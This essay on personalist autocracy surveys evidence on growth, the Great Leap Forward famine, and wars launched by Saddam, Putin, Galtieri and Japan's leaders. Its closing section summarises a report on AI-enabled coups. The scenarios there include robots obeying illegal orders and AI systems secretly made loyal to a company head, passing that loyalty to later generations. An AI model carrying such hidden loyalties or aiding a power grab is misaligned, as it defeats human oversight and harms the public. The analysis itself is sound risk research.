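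The six measures of personalism correlate only weakly, with pairwise correlations from 0.12 to 0.46 (1 would be perfect agreement), and they classify China under Mao inconsistently. The results change little when the study uses the same countries for different measures, so the disagreement seems to come from the measures themselves. Wright's score gives more weight to control of armed force, and perhaps a ruler's control over civilian offices does more economic damage than his control over armed force. Nobody predicted this, though, so it needs testing on other data.

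Where the penalty does appear, its likely causes differ by measure of personalism. With the power-consolidation measure, private investment is 4 to 5% lower in personalist autocracies than in other autocracies, and riots are more common. Investors may hold back because no party or legislature can stop the ruler from seizing what they build. With the veto-player measure, fewer children are in school, more of them die young, and civil war is more likely. Neither measure is associated with more inflation crises, less trade or fewer market reforms. Some personalist rulers have printed money until it was worthless, but on average this doesn't seem to distinguish them from other autocrats.

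A longer historical comparison gives some support to the idea that parties matter. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, which uses data on more than 180 states going back to 1789, finds that single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies. But autocracies with stronger legislatures or a broader base of support didn't grow faster, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that all checks on a ruler help the economy.

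### When a leader dies

Averages can't show how much depends on the individual ruler. Comparing growth under successive leaders is misleading because leaders often lose power when the economy is bad. Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy, so a lasting change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They excluded assassinations because economic trouble may provoke them.

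They found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough data, and compared average growth in the five years before and after each one. On average, growth barely changed. Leaders could still have mattered, because some successors may have been better than the dead leader and others worse. The test is therefore whether growth changed more than usual in either direction.

Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation, or typical spread, of about 6 percentage points. Two five-year averages would therefore differ by chance with a variance of 2 × 6² / 5 = 14.4, which is a typical difference of 3.8 points. Around the deaths, the variance was 31% higher than chance would produce. If the excess comes from differences in quality between the old leader and the new one, and the two are equally variable, each contributes half of it:

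14.4 × 0.312 / 2 ≈ 2.25

A leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which is a large effect. The figure would be higher if leaders tend to resemble their successors. When Jones and Olken repeated the test as if each leader's death had happened five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual in growth around the false dates, as one would expect if the deaths caused the changes seen around the real dates.

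The effect seems to come from autocracies. Around the deaths of 29 autocrats, the variance was 62% higher than normal, which implies an effect of 2.1 points a year. Around the deaths of 22 democratic leaders, it was no higher than normal. A rough calculation from these figures suggests a gap this large between the two groups would arise by chance a little over 10% of the time. But growth is steadier in democracies, so a leader effect of the same size should have been easier to see there.

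Autocrats who ruled without political parties had a large effect on economic growth, while those with parties had no detectable effect. Autocrats without legislatures also had a much larger effect than those with them. These comparisons are the closest the experiment comes to testing personalist rule, but the group without parties contains only nine leaders. Having a party also does not seem to guarantee that a leader is replaceable, since two of the most striking cases in the paper come from one-party states. Annual growth in China was 1.7% under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique it was -7.7% under Samora Machel and 2.4% afterwards.

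A ruler's death may also end the regime, especially a personalist one. Growth may then change because a different kind of government takes over, as happened in Spain after Franco, rather than because the new leader is more or less able. Jones and Olken tried leaving out the first year or two after each death, which accounts for temporary turmoil but not for a new constitution. Their result still shows that a great deal can depend on one man staying alive, but it is weaker evidence that rulers differ greatly in skill.

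Unusual changes in inflation also followed the deaths of autocrats, but not those of democratic leaders. Blattman and colleagues found that personalist regimes did not have more inflation crises on average. Both results make sense if some autocrats control inflation and others let it soar, so that policy depends on the ruler but is no worse overall.

Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict after a leader's death. This is some evidence against the idea that wars depend heavily on who rules, but conflicts are rare, and they warn that their sample may include too few deaths to detect an effect. Their main measure also combines civil wars with wars between states.

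A leader's time in office also did not predict how growth changed after his death, even among autocrats. If flattery and loyal but incompetent advisers gradually ruin policy, as the models of Egorov and Sonin and of Putkaradze suggest, growth should improve more after the death of a ruler who had been in power for thirty years than after the death of one who had been there for three. The study included too few autocrats to detect a modest pattern of this kind, but it should have detected a strong one.

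### Why some autocracies do well

Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu, in *Making Autocracy Work* (2007), attribute the successes to the incentives of the people who keep the ruler in office. These insiders have reason to dismiss a ruler who governs badly if they can remove him and keep their own positions, but they will protect even a terrible ruler if they expect to lose power with him. Insiders in personalist regimes usually do lose power when the ruler does.

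Besley and Kudamatsu found that successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. When a leader in a successful autocracy died of natural causes, the ruling group generally chose a successor without losing power. Both findings fit the theory, although prosperity may also make it easier to replace a leader peacefully. The argument resembles Weeks's account of the elite audience, except that insiders punish poor economic results instead of lost wars.

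### Telling good autocrats from lucky ones

Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate how much each leader had contributed to growth. They agree with Jones and Olken on the main point, that the underlying quality of leaders varies more in autocracies than in democracies, though their results are sometimes read as a rebuttal. They dispute whether anyone can tell which autocrats were good for growth.

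When a country grows 5 percentage points a year faster than expected under one ruler, the cause may be his skill, but it may also be high copper prices or conditions that make the country grow quickly under any leader. To estimate a leader's contribution, Easterly and Pennings take the leader's growth record, subtract part of the record of the country's other leaders, and shrink the remainder towards zero. They shrink it most for leaders with short terms and countries with volatile growth.

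In their simulations, each extra point of average growth during a leader's term indicated that the leader had contributed only 0.18 points. A leader with 5 extra points would therefore deserve credit for about 0.9. Giving leaders full credit for growth during their terms produced a typical error of 3.2 points, compared with 1.5 from assuming that all leaders were equally good. The best method reduced the error only to about 1.3.

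With real data, only about 45 of some 650 leaders had a contribution to growth clearly different from zero. Autocrats weren't overrepresented among them, because growth in autocracies is much noisier, which hides the larger differences between their rulers. In the published version, Easterly and Pennings (2025) write, slightly more cautiously, that leaders in non-democratic countries are "not much more likely" to stand out.

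In the earlier version, Seretse Khama of Botswana, who won competitive elections, has the largest clear positive contribution to growth. General Raoul Cédras, who overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president and brought on crippling foreign sanctions, has the most clearly negative one. Neither man is usually cited in arguments about whether dictators are good for growth.

Their method also has limits. It credits the leader with the work of his finance minister and central bank, and it has no equivalent of the randomly timed deaths that Jones and Olken used. It counts countries that moved in and out of democracy as autocracies. The results therefore support Jones and Olken's finding but are not a second proof of it. They do seriously weaken any argument based on one successful autocrat, because a run of good luck could produce much the same record.

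Easterly, in *Benevolent Autocrats*, points out that growth varies far more within a leader's term than between leaders, especially under autocracy. A ruler's fixed ability can't explain swings in growth during his own term. Changes in his decisions could, but so could droughts and oil prices. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, in *Electing for stability*, use several methods to separate the effect of the regime from such causes, and find that democracy reduced the volatility of output between 1960 and 2019.

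Economists sometimes call this wider spread of results the "autocratic gamble", but the possible gains may be narrower than the name suggests. In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025), Millemaci and colleagues compare more than 100 countries on how far their governments appear to have served the population's long-term interests. Democracies were at least as likely as autocracies to meet any given standard on that measure. Some autocracies grew very fast, but no similar group of autocracies had unusually good wider development. Millemaci and colleagues suspect that the fast growth came from the regimes' self-interest and not from unusually benevolent rulers.

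Nearly all of this evidence compares autocracies with democracies. In Blattman and colleagues' data, personalist regimes and other autocracies both have a much wider spread of growth rates than democracies, and personalist regimes differ from other autocracies mainly in their lower average growth. Jones and Olken's nine leaders without parties therefore remain the best evidence that results depend more on the ruler in personalist regimes than in other autocracies.

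### Whom rulers promote

Studies of real appointments partly support Egorov and Sonin's prediction that rulers will sometimes prefer loyal mediocrities. In *Subnational Appointments in Authoritarian Regimes* (2012), Ora John Reuter and Graeme Robertson examined which Russian regional governors Vladimir Putin's government reappointed. Delivering votes for the ruling party helped a governor keep his job more than running the regional economy well did. Delivering votes also takes ability, though not the kind that makes a region richer.

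*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, 2012) finds that Chinese officials who presided over fast growth rose no higher in the party than other officials. Ties to top leaders helped, but so did education and success in collecting revenue, which makes it hard to say that the party ignored competence.

Another study of China gives less reason for pessimism. In *Political Selection in China* (2015), Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim found that good economic results improved a provincial leader's chance of promotion more if he had ties to someone at the top. They suggest that such ties make a junior official loyal, so the leadership can promote an able one without fearing him. A system that connects able people to their seniors early in their careers might therefore avoid much of Egorov and Sonin's trade-off between loyalty and competence.

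Rulers may also change what they look for in appointees depending on the threats they face. In *How the Party Commands the Gun*, Daniel Mattingly found that Chinese leaders making army appointments relied more on officers with personal ties to them when they faced threats at home, and less when the main danger came from abroad.

Most of this research measures an official's ability by economic growth in his region. Easterly and Pennings's results suggest that this is a poor measure, because growth over a few years is mostly noise. A government that ignores growth when promoting officials may not care about ability, or it may recognize that growth is mostly luck. To prove that rulers choose less able officials, researchers would need a better measure of ability, and they would also have to show that those choices made policy worse.

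### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China within a few years. The party merged farms into huge communes and sent millions of peasants to smelt steel and dig canals. The famine that followed killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in the countryside, according to estimates in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* by Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015).

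Local officials competed to report record harvests, since doubting the campaign could end their careers. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958. It later revised that figure to about 200 million tonnes, and put the harvests at 170 million in 1959 and 144 million in 1960.

The state fed the cities by taking grain from the villages. It set each region's quota in advance, according to how much it expected the region to grow, and took a larger share from more productive regions. Suppose it wanted to leave everyone in two regions with 260 kg of grain, but the harvest in both was 15% smaller than expected:

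| Grain per person | Poorer region | Richer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 kg | 500 kg |
| Quota | 40 kg | 240 kg |
| Actual harvest | 255 kg | 425 kg |
| Left after the quota | 215 kg | 185 kg |

The richer region grows far more food but ends up with less. Exaggeration by its officials makes this much worse. If they had promised 600 kg of grain per person, the quota would have been 340 kg, leaving the growers with only 85 kg each.

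Meng, Qian and Yared found that rural death rates during the famine were higher in places that produced more food per person, which was not true in other years. They also found that the countryside as a whole kept enough grain to prevent a severe famine if it had been shared fairly evenly. A simple shortage would have hit the least productive areas hardest, so this is strong evidence that procurement was a major cause. Procurement doesn't account for every death, and it would have done much less harm if the Great Leap Forward hadn't also damaged the harvest.

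Fixed quotas had a rationale, since a government that adjusts its demands to the reported harvest gives every village a reason to hide grain. But the system was safe only if harvests stayed close to what planners expected, or if someone could quickly tell the planners when they didn't.

### Mao or the party

The Communist Party ran China before, during and after the famine, so party rule alone can't explain why the famine happened when it did. The state had required grain deliveries since 1953 without a disaster on this scale. The change in 1958 was a campaign that Mao championed, a year after a purge of critics had shown people the danger of objecting.

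The party's hierarchy still caused much of the damage. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (James Kung and Shuo Chen, 2011) compares provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had more to gain from promotion. The alternates took a larger share of the harvest, and more people died in their provinces. All these officials served under Mao, so his personality can't explain the difference between them. Ordinary career ambition could explain it, although what counted as impressive work depended on what Mao wanted.

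False reports don't fully explain the famine either, because Mao heard the truth from his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who criticized the Leap in a private letter to him in the summer of 1959. Mao denounced Peng before the party leadership and had him dismissed, and a new campaign against doubters followed. That August, before the famine's deadliest year, the government cut its claim for the 1958 harvest to 250 million tonnes, so the leaders knew that the earlier figure was badly wrong. By then the more serious problem was that nobody at the top could make Mao change course, and Peng's fate discouraged others from trying.

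The Soviet Union offers a rough comparison. Under Stalin, the party presided over a terrible famine in the early 1930s. When the harvest failed in 1963, Khrushchev bought large quantities of grain abroad, and his colleagues removed him the following year, partly because of his record in agriculture. The country was much richer by 1963, which must have helped, but the contrast suggests that a communist party is considerably less likely to let a famine continue when its leader answers to his colleagues.

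Mao's personal power is probably the main reason the Great Leap Forward began and continued after its failure was known, while the party's quotas and promotions explain much of the death toll. A dictator with the same ideas but without a large, obedient party might have been unable to carry them out in every village in China.

Mao's colleagues eventually objected. At a party conference in early 1962, Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, blamed the disaster mainly on human error. Mao criticized himself and let others run more of the economy. Four years later he launched the Cultural Revolution against many of those colleagues, including Liu, who died in custody in 1969.

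## Case histories of decisions for war

Like the Great Leap Forward, a disastrous war can come from false reports, from a ruler nobody can overrule, or from both. To see what went wrong in a decision for war, it helps to ask what the leader believed, what better-informed people under him knew, whether anyone could have stopped him, and what happened to him afterwards.

Weeks's *Dictators at War and Peace* examines several decisions for war, including Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, the Argentine junta's seizure of the Falklands and the wars of communist North Vietnam. Vladimir Putin launched his full-scale invasion of Ukraine eight years after the book was published, so Weeks can't have shaped her theory to fit it.

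### Saddam Hussein and Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The evidence about the decision is unusually good because American forces captured the regime's archive in 2003. History News Network's *Hussein Wanted Soviets to Head Off U.S. in 1991* reports that the archive contains 2,300 hours of recorded meetings and millions of pages of documents.

Daniel Chardell's *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) argues that Saddam invaded mainly out of fear of the United States and Israel. The usual explanation is money. Iraq owed about $80 billion after its war with Iran, and Kuwait was pumping more oil than its quota allowed, which lowered the price of Iraq's oil. Saddam thought that Soviet decline would leave the United States unchecked for about five years, until Japan and Europe caught up, and that it would use the time to undermine him with Israel's help.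 From December 1989 he received intelligence reports that Israel was planning a surprise attack, like its bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. By the following summer he had concluded that Kuwait was overproducing oil to weaken Iraq before the attack came.

Saddam told a visitor that autumn that "the battle is broader than Kuwait", but by then he had reason to make the invasion sound defensive. He had voiced the same fears since late 1989, before his open quarrel with Kuwait, and those earlier statements are better evidence. Al Majalla, a Saudi-owned magazine, says it has documents showing that he began preparing the invasion after the war with Iran ended in 1988. But most of the preparations it lists are diplomatic, such as his alliance with Yasser Arafat, and he might have made them without planning to invade.

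According to *Saddam Hussein and the US Origins of the First Gulf War*, which draws on research in the captured records, Saddam knew that the Americans would respond quickly and with force if he invaded Kuwait. This contradicts the popular story that he expected them to stand aside because their ambassador had told him, a week before the invasion, that they took no position on his dispute with Kuwait. He misjudged how the war would go. In the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*, a summary of talks by three specialists, the historian Amatzia Baram says Saddam was confident that his troops could fight the Americans to a standstill, and that their fear of casualties would then bring him a favourable ceasefire.

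His advisers did little to correct him. Baram says they believed their survival depended on never giving him bad news. Kevin Woods, who led a study of the archive, adds that Saddam accepted raw reports from his intelligence services but refused their analysis, so he had to interpret American policy himself. Senior Iraqi officers told interviewers after the 2003 invasion that he chose the commanders of the unit guarding the regime for family ties, stupidity and cowardice. This is about the closest historical example of Egorov and Sonin's ruler who prefers a weak adviser, although the officers had just lost a war and had some reason to disparage their rivals.

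It is less clear that Saddam's advisers knew better. Chardell finds that Saddam and his circle argued heatedly about the collapse of Soviet power, and that the Iraqi leadership as a whole came to believe in the plot. Had the advisers been free to speak, they might have corrected his view of the American army but confirmed his view of American intentions.

He told his leadership council about the invasion four hours before the troops crossed the border, so its members had no realistic chance to stop him.

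### Putin and Ukraine

We have no captured archive on Russia's decision to invade Ukraine. Most of what we know comes from anonymous officials, many of them in governments hostile to Russia, and from Russian insiders who may want to distance themselves from a plan that failed.

Accounts of what Putin believed mostly agree. Officials and analysts quoted by the Portland Press Herald said he expected a quick victory and thought he could manage any reaction at home. In the last days before the invasion, the FSB, Russia's main security service, told its informants in Kyiv to leave the city but leave their house keys behind. AlterNet's *How Vladimir Putin's spies in Ukraine blew it for him in Ukraine* (2022) reports this, citing a Washington Post investigation. The instruction makes sense only if the FSB expected to be in the city soon.

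The accounts differ much more on what Putin's subordinates knew. The officials quoted in Hot Air's *Russia’s spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed* (2022) couldn't say whether FSB analysts had misjudged Ukraine or judged it correctly and not told Putin. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IStories* (2022) describes the FSB department responsible for Ukraine as incompetent and known for "selling air". According to The Conversation's *Ukraine war*, Putin's staff blocked unwelcome intelligence, and rival agencies competed to please him.

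Some of these failings have little to do with fear of the ruler. RUSI's *No War for Old Spies* blames outdated Soviet attitudes. Alina Polyakova, who heads a Washington think tank, told the Press Herald that Russia had never built up expertise on Ukraine because it didn't regard Ukraine as a real country. A committee of Russian officials with the same training and prejudices might have made the same mistake.

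At least one senior official, deputy chief of staff Dmitry Kozak, told Putin at a meeting three days before the invasion that it would be a disaster, and kept arguing with him alone afterwards. Russian television showed none of this. The account comes from a Guardian investigation, relayed in Hvylya's *Kozak tried to talk Putin out of war*. Egorov and Sonin also write that Putin ignored military and foreign policy experts before the war unless they fully supported it, and that he had given senior government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards.

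So Putin, like Mao, heard at least one objection and overruled it. But Kozak was badly placed to persuade him. He didn't know whether Putin planned a limited operation or a full-scale war, and Razom UA's *Putin approved a plan for a full‑scale war as early as 2020* reports that Kozak had earlier thought American warnings were exaggerated.

Putin's secrecy left others even less able to object. Hvylya reports that he did not tell his foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, about the plan, and that the CIA thought only a handful of non-military officials knew the details until very late. The head of foreign intelligence was also surprised, according to the journalist Farida Rustamova, cited in UnHerd (2022). Any government planning an attack wants to keep it secret, but few would keep it from the foreign minister. An analyst quoted in DW's *Who belongs to Putin's inner circle?* (2022) said that Putin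 had once acted like a chairman who listened to his shareholders and now behaved like a czar.

The timing of Putin's decision is uncertain. Razom UA, also relaying the Guardian, dates his approval of the plan to 2020, while Reader Supported News' *US Intelligence Says Putin Made a Last-Minute Decision to Invade Ukraine* reports that he decided just before the invasion. Both could be true, since a ruler can approve a plan long before he decides to use it.

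Governments with freer advisers also misjudged Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Many European leaders, and Ukraine's own president, doubted that Russia would invade, as NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming* recounts. The CIA and MI6 knew the plan in detail, according to Taipei Times (2026), which draws on more than 100 interviews. But American officials also thought Kyiv might fall within days. Putin's belief in a quick victory therefore isn't good evidence by itself that frightened subordinates had misled him.

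### Two disasters by committee

Argentina's junta landed troops on the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it claimed, on 2 April 1982. Britain retook the islands within eleven weeks. Egorov and Sonin call the defeat "highly predictable", though they concede that the junta had reasons to expect a muted response. Reviewers debate the decision with Weeks in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), and one of them, Alex Weisiger, thinks the gamble was risky but not unreasonable. British officials had said in secret talks that they would cede the islands if the inhabitants agreed, and Britain would have to land troops thousands of miles from home, with no base nearby, to retake them.

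Weeks agrees that one can rationalize the decision, but argues that civilians facing the same situation would have been less likely to use force. They would probably have gone to the United Nations, where many countries supported decolonization, and paid more attention to politics in Britain. But a military outlook can't be the whole explanation, because, as Weisiger points out, the same junta accepted a diplomatic process in its dispute with Chile over the Beagle Channel, even though it led to an unfavourable settlement.

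General Leopoldo Galtieri, Argentina's president, had colleagues who could stop him from invading the Falklands, but they wanted the war. Hein Goemans argues that Galtieri feared the navy commander, Jorge Anaya, who had backed his rise to the presidency in return for action on the islands. The threat was plausible, because members of the junta had overthrown the previous president, Roberto Viola, in 1981 for talking to union leaders and bringing civilians into his cabinet (Frantz and Ezrow 2011, *The Politics of Dictatorship*).

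Goemans and Weeks disagree about what Galtieri thought would happen to him if he lost office. By Goemans's count, 38% of the South American leaders who left office between 1945 and 1982 did so irregularly, and about three-quarters of those suffered exile, prison or death. Weeks replies that deposed junta leaders, a narrower group, were seldom punished severely. She also thinks Anaya and the others favoured the war for its own sake, so Galtieri had no need to gamble in desperation. In both accounts, his elite audience made war more likely.

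Japan's leaders attacked the United States in December 1941 after months of formal meetings. An American oil embargo that summer had left the navy with dwindling fuel, and the army refused to give up its conquests in China to get the embargo lifted. The leaders had heard the bad news and knew that American industry was far larger than Japan's. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned Fumimaro Konoe, then prime minister, that he could promise success for only six months to a year. The leaders hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to negotiate.

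Civilian politicians had little power to prevent the war. Alexander Downes explains in the roundtable that under the 1889 constitution the army or navy could bring down a government by withdrawing its minister. The army in Manchuria had started a war in 1931 against the prime minister's orders, naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932, and soldiers killed several top civilian leaders in a failed revolt in 1936. Konoe resigned in October 1941 when he couldn't persuade the army to compromise, and his army minister, General Hideki Tojo, replaced him.

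Weeks classes Japan as a junta from 1937, even under a civilian prime minister, because officers decided whether he kept his job. Downes would put it in a separate category of civilian governments with a military audience, in which a leader may lose office for opposing a war. The choice matters because Japan fought four of the eight wars Weeks records for juntas.

Both disasters fit Weeks's theory, since she expects juntas to fight more than machines. But they count against the simpler idea that sharing power prevents reckless wars, because colleagues who can remove a leader will restrain him only if they are more cautious than he is.

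### North Vietnam's wars and America's in Iraq

North Vietnam was far from peaceful, fighting the United States, South Vietnam and Cambodia, but Weeks uses it as an example of a party leadership that chose its wars with care. Its leaders consulted one another extensively, which she thinks helped them choose better policies. Weisiger finds this persuasive, and thinks their strategy was effective largely because they answered to a wider group. They correctly expected the Americans to tire of the war first.

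That success can make their decision-making look better than it was. In 1967 the regime arrested officials and officers, including critics of its policy. The Tet Offensive of 1968 failed to set off the popular uprising its planners wanted, and their forces suffered enormous losses. The invasion of Cambodia brought down the Khmer Rouge in 1979 but provoked a Chinese attack and led to a ten-year occupation.

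Ideology might also explain some of the caution of party regimes. More than 60% of the years Weeks classes as machine rule were under communist governments, and a leader who believes communism will win eventually can wait. Weisiger raised this objection, but in his rough check, non-communist machines such as Mexico and Tanzania seemed to account for most of the peaceful record, which counts against the idea.

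Democracies also start wars based on false beliefs. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq didn't have. *Operation Overshare* (Harper's, 2022) describes the claims American and British intelligence made before the invasion as misleading and often false. A month before the invasion, General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The deputy defence secretary publicly dismissed his estimate. Congress could have refused to authorize the war, but a large majority had voted for it.

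Egorov and Sonin regard the American war in Iraq as different from the wars of Galtieri, Saddam and Putin because the invasion went as planned and the war never threatened stability in the United States. It was still a disaster for Iraqis. The United States could withstand its losses mainly because it was rich and far away, so its ability to do so doesn't show that it made the decision well.

### How the leaders fared

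| Leader | Start of the war | Time in office afterwards | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein | August 1990 | 12 years 8 months | American invasion; hanged in 2006 |
| Vladimir Putin | February 2022 | More than 4½ years | Still in power in October 2026 |
| Leopoldo Galtieri | April 1982 | 11 weeks | Removed by fellow officers; later imprisoned |
| Hideki Tojo | December 1941 | 2 years 7 months | Lost the support of other leaders; hanged in 1948 |
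| George W. Bush | March 2003 | 5 years 10 months | Re-elected in 2004; left at the end of his second term |

Insiders removed Galtieri and Tojo when their wars went badly, but they didn't remove Saddam and haven't removed Putin, which is roughly what Weeks would predict for the four dictatorships. Egorov and Sonin trace Saddam's execution to Kuwait, but he fell more than a decade after his defeat there, following a separate American decision. Bush's case shows that a leader can keep his job after a serious mistake even when voters are free to dismiss him.

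Putin's fate is still undecided. In late August 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe went to Moscow to urge a quick end to the war, arguing that Russia's military and economic position was getting worse. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026) reports, citing one source close to the Kremlin, that Putin had cleared time to see Ratcliffe but dropped the meeting after being briefed on his message. This would be weak evidence that Putin avoids bad news, because he had already heard the news in the briefing, and refusing a meeting is also an ordinary bargaining tactic.

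### What the cases leave out

A case history can show whether a proposed cause was present. Saddam's advisers were afraid to speak, and he decided to invade Kuwait after consulting almost no one. But the same advisers were afraid of him in years when he attacked nobody. Historians choose the Kuwait case because it ended badly, so a set of cases chosen this way can't show how often fear and secrecy lead to war.

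Putin again kept the decision to a small circle when he seized Crimea in 2014. Brookings notes that his moves in this period left even some government insiders guessing. Russia took the peninsula with very little fighting, so the episode seldom appears in lists of dictators' blunders.

Rulers who stay at peace are even easier to overlook. *The Foreign Policies of Africa's Personalist Regimes* (Clark 2023) finds that some of these regimes respect the norm against intervening in neighbouring states while others don't. Clark contrasts Central Africa with the Great Lakes region, where Rwanda and Uganda have repeatedly sent troops into Congo. All these rulers put their own survival first, so personalist rule alone can't explain why only some of them intervene.

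Goemans argues that regime type can't explain why a regime went to war in one year and not five years earlier, because type is constant in Weeks's theory. To show that type mattered, he argues, one would have to work out what a junta or a machine would have done in the same position. He also argues that the case histories can't easily separate her explanations from one another. According to a review on the blog Diplomatizzando, the case studies also don't address whether conflict itself had helped the dictators consolidate power.

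Close study can also overturn an apparent success for the theory, such as Egypt in 1967. Weeks classes President Gamal Abdel Nasser as a strongman, and he helped provoke a war with Israel, lost it badly and stayed in office. But Downes, drawing on work by Risa Brooks, says Nasser didn't control his own army. His military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, sent troops into the Sinai without consulting him, and the intelligence agencies under Amer were too busy spying on Nasser to learn much about Israel. Nasser secured control of the army only after the defeat. Weeks accepts that the case is hard to classify.

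Hindsight also makes these decisions hard to judge. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2024), in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, discuss how uncertainty and luck make it hard to tell whether a leader is good at foreign policy, and propose "relative foresight" as a fairer standard than results. Compared with other forecasts at the time, Putin's military forecast was less foolish than it now appears, because American officials also expected Kyiv to fall, though Kozak's forecast was better than both.

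### Whether bad intelligence is typical

Frantz and Ezrow tried to generalize beyond individual cases. They argue that personalist rulers mostly take advice from friends and relatives, while officials in party and military regimes usually have to rise through an organization, which gives them better training and some independence. They therefore expect personalist rulers to receive worse military intelligence, misread other states' threats more often, and make more foreign policy errors.

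To test this, Frantz and Ezrow compared how often different kinds of dictators misread signals during disputes. They say that the tests throughout their book consistently show a relationship between a dictatorship's institutions and its behaviour. This is some evidence that the problem goes beyond Saddam. But any study of misread signals has to decide which threats a ruler should have believed, and it is hard to judge that without being influenced by which threats the other side carried out. A ruler may also understand a threat and decide to risk it, as Saddam seems to have done over Kuwait.

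Their argument also suggests why opponents might misread a personalist ruler. If colleagues would overthrow a military dictator for backing down, other states can believe his threats and give way before the dispute escalates. A personalist ruler can back down safely, so other states may doubt his threats and stand firm even when he means them.

After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Erica Frantz said in the Niskanen Center's *Putin's War and Personalist Authoritarianism* that personalist rulers make unwise choices partly because they have purged the people who might tell them the truth. Kozak's warning suggests that Putin hadn't purged all of them. The Falklands War is harder for the general argument to explain, because the professional officers in Argentina's junta misread Britain about as badly as any personalist ruler might have.

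### Elected leaders

Frantz thinks similar dangers arise when an elected leader dominates his party. In *The Rise of Personalist Leaders Is Fueling Unpredictable Global Conflict*, an interview with Gultasli shortly after the American elections of November 2025, she said Donald Trump had turned the Republican Party into a personalist one. The usual sign of such a party is that its leader founded it, which Trump didn't. Her evidence is that party leaders backed his false claim to have won the 2020 election, and that most of them came to fear contradicting him. She also points out that he has dismissed senior military officers, appointed loyalists across the bureaucracy and used the National Guard in cities run by Democrats.

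Frantz expects this to make war through miscalculation more likely, because opponents can't tell which threats a leader means if he can back down freely. She and Ezrow made much the same argument about dictators.

She still counted the United States as a democracy, because its 2024 presidential election was free and fair. She noted that voters in Brazil and Slovenia had removed leaders of this kind, and called the midterm elections of November 2026 the real test. Trump's supporters would reject her reading, since they see an elected president taking proper control of the executive branch.

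Her warning about war also depends on research about dictatorships. A president who dominates his party still faces courts, a free press and voters, so the effect may be much weaker. Political scientists disagree about how much leaders suffer for backing down. If the penalty is usually small, removing it wouldn't make threats much harder to interpret.

*Do Populists Escalate International Disputes?* (Destradi and Plagemann, 2024) compares populist governments in Bolivia, India and the Philippines with the non-populist governments before or after them, using two disputes in each country and interviews with 71 experts. Populists escalated a dispute when they used it heavily to rally supporters at home and also kept the decisions in their own hands. When they did little of either, policy didn't become more hostile.

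Six disputes in three countries can't establish a general rule, and a more hostile policy falls far short of war. But Destradi and Plagemann compare each country with itself and include disputes that didn't escalate, which avoids the main weakness of studying famous disasters. Personal control can also make a policy less hostile. When Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines in 2016, an international tribunal was about to rule against China in a case his predecessor had brought. Duterte chose not to press the ruling and sought better relations with Beijing.

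## What changes if AI replaces the people a ruler depends on

Even leaders who make all the decisions themselves have always needed other people to carry them out. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the small research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and ordinary workers, and took orders from one person, that person could seize and run a country without anyone else's cooperation.

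The report describes several ways this could happen. In one, an army under threat from a rival rushes to buy AI-controlled robots, and the developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out. In another, the head of an AI company tells its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty on to the next, and eventually the army is using systems that answer to him. A few people might also keep exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, planning and weapons design.

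All of this assumes AI that outperforms top human experts at such work, and most of the military scenarios also assume robots that can fully replace soldiers. But a plotter wouldn't have to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

Whether a coup leads to personalist rule depends mostly on what happens afterwards. Generals who seize power together can often remove the one they put in charge, and he may need years to get rid of them. A ruler with enough AI could use it to replace even his closest allies as soon as he took power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call this "unitary leadership". They think a company chief, who currently depends on a board and senior executives, could achieve it too.

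No ruler has ever replaced the people they depend on with AI, so any account of how such a regime would behave must be inferred from rulers who did depend on other people. These inferences are much less certain than the findings about those rulers.

AI could also weaken insiders without taking over their work. The political scientist José Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, points to China, where one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the new commission that oversees science and technology, and the state promotes AI firms that follow Xi's priorities. If the people who succeed in AI owe their success to Xi, he could rely on them instead of the established elite. Kaire doesn't think anyone knows yet how far this will go.

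### Faster and further

AI could let a leader gather power faster, giving insiders and foreign governments less time to react. It could also leave him less restrained than any ruler in the historical data.

AI could help a ruler gain power faster without replacing the people he depends on, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a president uses AI to find legal loopholes, prosecute opponents and win over voters, and in two years gains the control that would once have taken him ten. He still relies on human officials and soldiers, so the record of past personalist rulers is a reasonable guide to what he will do. Alternatively, suppose a party regime replaces its soldiers with robots over thirty years, for ordinary military reasons. By the end of that period, its leader may no longer depend on other people.

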